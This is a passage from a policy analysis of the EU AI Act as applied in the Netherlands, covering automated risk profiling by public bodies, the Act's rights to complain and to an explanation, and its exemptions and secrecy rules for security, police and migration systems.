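The Dutch data protection authority is more permissive. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In its advice on risk selection, which predates the commission's report, the authority concluded that a public body may use software to select cases even if no specific law allows it. The body may use the selection only to decide whether to take a step such as asking questions or gathering information, and a human must give the case meaningful attention before there are any consequences. The body must also meet other conditions and respect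 fundamental rights.

Public service bodies want to keep the option of using automated risk selection. NPD, a network of these bodies, calls it "essential" for them in *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026), its response to research it had commissioned. The network accepts that these tools call for care, and takes five safeguards from the data protection authority as its starting point.

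The authority and the commission are partly answering different questions, since a practice can be lawful and still be a bad idea. But they also seem to disagree about when the harm begins. Under the authority's advice, consequences come after an official has looked at the case. The commission considers being picked out already harmful when it keeps happening to the same groups. The DUO case supports the commission's view. Students with a migration background were more likely to be checked, and DUO apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination. Even if a careful official had cleared all of those students, they would still have faced more checks than their classmates.

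The authority's advice would not have excused DUO, because equal treatment law also applies to the selection. But somebody would have had to measure the effect in time, and a rule about human review does not ensure that anyone does.

Others have joined the call for a stop. Amnesty International wants a legal ban on risk profiling algorithms in government and wants authorities to stop using them in the meantime, according to van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*. On 10 June, a motion in the Dutch parliament by Beckerman (2026), *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, asked the government to carry out the commission's recommendations. The government had said it would respond to the May report and the commission's final report together. The AI Act does not prevent a stop, because it allows authorities to use high-risk systems but does not require them to.

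If the government continues profiling, the commission wants it to show, on its own initiative, that a system has no directly or indirectly discriminatory effects, and to keep monitoring the system. Article 27 requires much less, because a municipality meets its duty by describing a risk of discrimination and what it will do if the risk materialises. It can then start using the system immediately.

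## Rights to complain and to an explanation, and the exemptions for security, police and migration

Once a municipality starts using a system, the people it scores have to find out about it and object for themselves. Benaissa and Houwing thought the 2021 draft gave them almost no means of doing this, with no right to check the results and no insight into how the system worked. In some cases people could learn that they were dealing with AI, but Bits of Freedom objected that even this came with sweeping exceptions.

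In her 2023 paper for the data protection authority, Benaissa described people who suspect that something is wrong but cannot prove it. Writing for Bits of Freedom, she said that organisations often use the difficulty of explaining automated decisions as an excuse. She argued, much as she had in 2021, that technology is the wrong tool if it makes a decision impossible to explain and check. This is a strict standard, since a model that nobody can fully explain may still make fewer mistakes than a tired official. But it adds little for benefits decisions, because Dutch authorities already have to give reasons for them.

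She also wanted a supervisor that citizens could complain to. The data protection authority had a new directorate to coordinate algorithm supervision, but it did not take complaints from citizens and had no extra powers. Benaissa did not consider it a real algorithm supervisor. She asked for active supervision, with fines, because organisations seemed able to put citizens at risk without being punished.

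The final Act contains a right to complain (Article 85) and a right to an explanation (Article 86), neither of which was in the Commission's draft.

### Complaining to a supervisor

Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The complaint can be about a provider or a deployer, and about any class of system subject to any of the Act's rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act decoded*, complainants do not seem to need a personal interest or to have suffered damage, and companies could use the right against their competitors.

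*European Parliament on AI Act* (2023), written by two EDRi staff members and published by Social Europe, reports that Parliament voted in June 2023 against letting public-interest organisations bring complaints. The final wording allows "any natural or legal person" to complain, which includes these organisations. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists them among those who can use the European Commission's complaint form. Bits of Freedom could therefore complain about a benefits system without first finding a recipient who dares to be named.

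A complaint under the AI Act resembles a report of a faulty product, in that it may help the inspectors but does not settle anything for the person who makes it. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reprints the wording, which requires an authority to take complaints "into account" in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline and does not entitle the complainant to a ruling or compensation. Under EU data protection law, the authority must look into a complaint and report back, and the complainant can go to court if they hear nothing for three months. People can also sue the organisation that misused their data and claim damages.

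The legislators did not think they had to offer more. They wrote in the preamble (*Recital 170*, European Commission) that EU and national law already provide effective remedies, which the right to complain leaves intact. Dutch benefit recipients can object to a decision and then appeal, but so could the parents in the childcare benefits scandal.

Where to complain about an AI system depends on who supervises it. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints, but not anonymous ones, about systems that only the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, and AI on very large online platforms. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. These will usually include complaints about software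 used by benefits offices, police forces and migration services.

Dutch citizens may have trouble finding the right office for a complaint, because the government plans to have ten market surveillance authorities. The plan, described to parliament in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), was still a draft law in April. The data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate would coordinate the ten authorities. Members of the D66 party noted in written questions, published by the Tweede Kamer, that the authorities will have to cooperate and share knowledge. The draft adds no national requirements to those of the Act, according to the legal news site Conventus Law, so it is unlikely to give complainants a stronger right.

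The data protection authority had already complained in March about the lack of progress on supervision, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). Other countries were late too. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported that only a few had notified the Commission of their contact points by the summer, and the Netherlands was not among those it named. In November, El Boujdaini and Kathmann's *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s* (2026) still asked for an inventory of what supervision of the Act requires.

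Benaissa's accessible supervisor would also have to handle more complaints with less money. Van Trigt (2026) reports in *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ontvangt veel klachten over camera's* that the data protection authority received over 13,500 complaints and tips about data protection in 2025, 75 per cent more than the year before. Monterie (2026) reports in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* that the authority's budget for 2027 is 56.8 million euros, 3.1 million less than in 2026.

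Organisations can also go to court with, or on behalf of, the people affected, but the Act helps only some of those people. It amends the EU directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations sue traders to protect consumers. According to the European Union, that amendment has applied since 27 July 2026. It could help bank customers whom a credit model treats unfairly, but it does little for benefit recipients, because a municipality deciding on social assistance is not acting as a trader. They depend on national law. In the Netherlands, a group of organisations used a general collective action to have the SyRI system stopped in 2020.

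### Asking for an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies only where other EU law, mostly data protection law, does not already provide it.

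| | Article 86 of the AI Act | EU data protection law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions covered | Also those in which an official has the last word | Fully automated decisions with serious effects |
| Systems covered | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | Any system that processes personal data |
| What the person gets | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and access to their own data |
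| Fines for refusing | Not in the Act's own list, so up to each country | Up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of turnover |

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, has published an article arguing that the new right may have limited effect because it overlaps with the older one. The overlap has grown since 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it relies heavily on it. Still, public authorities often point out that a human takes the final decision. Article 86 is useful because it requires them to give an explanation even then.

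The word "decision" may also let them avoid giving an explanation. The municipality that scores benefit recipients for fraud could argue that choosing whom to investigate has no legal effects, and that it stopped a resident's benefit because of what the inspector found at her door. On that reading, she would get an explanation of the inspector's findings but not of how she was selected for investigation. Each explanation could be accurate even if inspectors visited only one kind of household and therefore found irregularities only there.

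Article 86 therefore meets part of the 2021 objection. People will get some insight into the system, but not a right to check whether its output was correct and lawful. For example, an explanation need not include how often the software is wrong. Benaissa's position in 2023 was that authorities must do without technology they cannot explain, but the Act has no such general rule.

The right to an explanation also applies only to high-risk systems. Social Europe reported that Parliament rejected a right to an explanation for all AI systems in the same June 2023 vote. The final law kept the limit to high-risk systems. If a provider successfully claims the Article 6(3) exemption, the people affected lose their right to an explanation under the Act, along with the other high-risk safeguards.

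### What people can use now

The July 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules but not the chapter that contains Articles 85 and 86, so on paper both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, had already given that date for the right to an explanation.

The AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The right to complain works from that date, at least where an authority exists to receive complaints. People can complain about a banned practice or an unlabelled deepfake. A complaint that a municipality has skipped its fundamental rights assessment would fail before December 2027, because the municipality does not have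 that duty until then.

The right to an explanation is harder to use. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until 2 December 2027. A demand for an Article 86 explanation in 2026 therefore seems very unlikely to succeed. A lawyer could argue that a system is "listed in Annex III" whatever the date, but Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reprints, makes that difficult. It contains the grace period for systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, which includes every system in use today.

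Public authorities must make their older systems comply by August 2030 in any case, but private companies have no such deadline. A bank could keep using a credit model from 2026 as long as its design stays much the same, and its customers would have to rely on data protection law.

Deployers will also have to tell people when a high-risk system makes or supports decisions about them. This duty, in Article 26(11), is one of the delayed rules and does not apply yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* connects it with the amendment that took effect in July, which could lead readers to think it already applies. Until it does, people who want an explanation of a decision may not know that a high-risk system was involved.

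### National security and defence

An AI system falls outside the Act if its only use is in national security, defence or the military. This exemption also covers companies that analyse data for an intelligence service. If the police later use the same software in an ordinary burglary investigation, the Act does apply. Outsiders can hardly check whether a system is exempt, because they would have to know what an intelligence service uses it for.

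Governments have a strong legal argument for the national security exemption. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and a law about the single market is an odd tool for overseeing intelligence services. But the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. That case was about what governments could demand from telecom companies, so it does not settle how intelligence services may use their own software. Still, it suggests that the Act's exemption for private suppliers may be wider than the treaties require.

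In her 2023 interview with CIVICUS, Benaissa said the coalition of civil society groups wanted limits on harmful and discriminatory surveillance by national security, police and migration authorities. The Act sets no such limits for national security. Security services are still subject to human rights law and national oversight bodies, but nobody can use the Act's right to complain (Article 85) or right to an explanation (Article 86) against them for national security work.

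### Facial recognition in public places

Many of the Act's bans come with detailed qualifications and exceptions, as Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. For example, the police may use live remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition on street cameras, in public places for only three purposes. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life, and to look for suspects of sixteen kinds of serious crime, such as murder, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

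National law must permit such use, and a judge or an independent authority must approve it in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours.

In a 2021 letter, Benaissa and Houwing complained that the exceptions made the ban ineffective. The legislators later narrowed the exceptions a little from the draft, which covered 32 kinds of crime and set the threshold at a maximum sentence of three years. The letter also raised four objections to the ban itself. The final text fully met one and partly met another.

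The draft definition applied only where the police did not know beforehand whether the person they were looking for would be present. Bits of Freedom thought this wording would invite dispute. The definition now omits it and covers identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance.

They also objected that the ban covered identification but not other biometric surveillance. The Act now bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, the use of biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or religion, and the untargeted scraping of facial images. Parliament's version had also banned emotion recognition by the police and at borders, but the final law allows both as high-risk uses.

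The other two objections still apply. One was that the ban covered only live identification, even though the delay before identification could be anything from a millisecond to a month. The Act counts identification after a short delay as live, but the ban does not cover an officer who runs yesterday's footage of a demonstration through facial recognition. Parliament had wanted to ban most identification from recordings too, and Benaissa counted that as a success in 2023. The final law instead classes it as high-risk. From December 2027 the police will need approval to search recordings for a particular suspect, but not to make a first identification of a possible suspect based on facts linked to the offence.

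The remaining objection was that the ban covered only law enforcement, while companies also used such systems on a large scale. The ban still does not apply to a shop that scans its customers' faces. Data protection law fills some of this gap. In 2024, for example, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a fine of 30.5 million euros on Clearview AI, an American company that had built a database of scraped faces.

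### Predicting crime and assessing migrants

The ban on predicting crime applies only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits, so the police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. This makes sense for a detective who has a fingerprint and wants help searching the files. It is less clear how many facts are enough. If AI produced a list like Amsterdam's Top400, the list might fall outside the ban because it included earlier arrests, and would then be high-risk.

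The ban also covers only predictions about people, so software used to choose which streets to patrol falls outside it. Annex III does not clearly list such software either. Yet Benaissa warned the Dutch senators that police records send officers back to where they have already been, and that warning applies most directly to this kind of system.

In migration, high-risk uses include lie detectors, risk assessments of travellers and software that helps officials examine asylum applications. According to Social Europe, Parliament declined in 2023 to ban AI that facilitates illegal pushbacks or profiles migrants in a discriminatory way. Such conduct can still break other laws, but the Act does not separately ban using AI for it.

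Many of these systems also have more time to comply. AI components in service before 2 August 2027 in large EU databases, such as the Schengen Information System, the Visa Information System and Eurodac (which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints), have until 31 December 2030, according to Eduverse's text. The Act's bans already apply to them.

### The closed part of the register

Police, migration, asylum and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a closed section of the EU database, which only the European Commission and certain national supervisors can see. Unlike public entries, such as those for benefits systems, closed entries do not have to describe the data a system uses or its logic, or include a summary of the authority's fundamental rights assessment. Supervisors can ask for the documents, but if an authority has built its own system, the technical file stays on its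 premises and only staff with security clearance may see it.

Some secrecy is reasonable because a smuggler who knows which travel patterns the software flags will choose another route, and a suspect notified that software has flagged him may destroy evidence. Some of this information should stay secret for as long as an investigation lasts, and some for longer.

Police officers might keep stopping a young man because software has ranked him as likely to offend. He would know about the stops but not about the software. He could not look the system up, and police data protection law lets countries delay or withhold the notice that might have told him about it. A stop may not count as a decision under Article 86, and if it does, national law can still restrict his right to an explanation. He could complain under Article 85, but he would need grounds to think that someone had infringed the Act,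 and all he could describe is being stopped often. The authority that received his complaint might well treat it as one about police officers.

Complaining is even harder for an asylum seeker, who may not speak the language, may have only days to appeal, and depends on the authority she would be complaining about. Her lawyer can ask a court for the file, but only if the lawyer suspects that software was involved.

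When the police refuse someone access to their own data, a data protection authority can check the file on that person's behalf, though it may tell them little more than that it has done so. Equality bodies can look for patterns that no individual could see. According to the European Union's preamble, under the amended Article 77 they request documentation kept under the Act from the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any powers they already had to go directly to the police. These checks still depend on someone suspecting that a particular system should be examined.

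The legislators could have kept the tactics secret without hiding the systems. A suspect could not learn how to lower his score from an entry stating that a police force uses software to rank people by their risk of offending, but the young man's lawyer could use that entry in the complaint.
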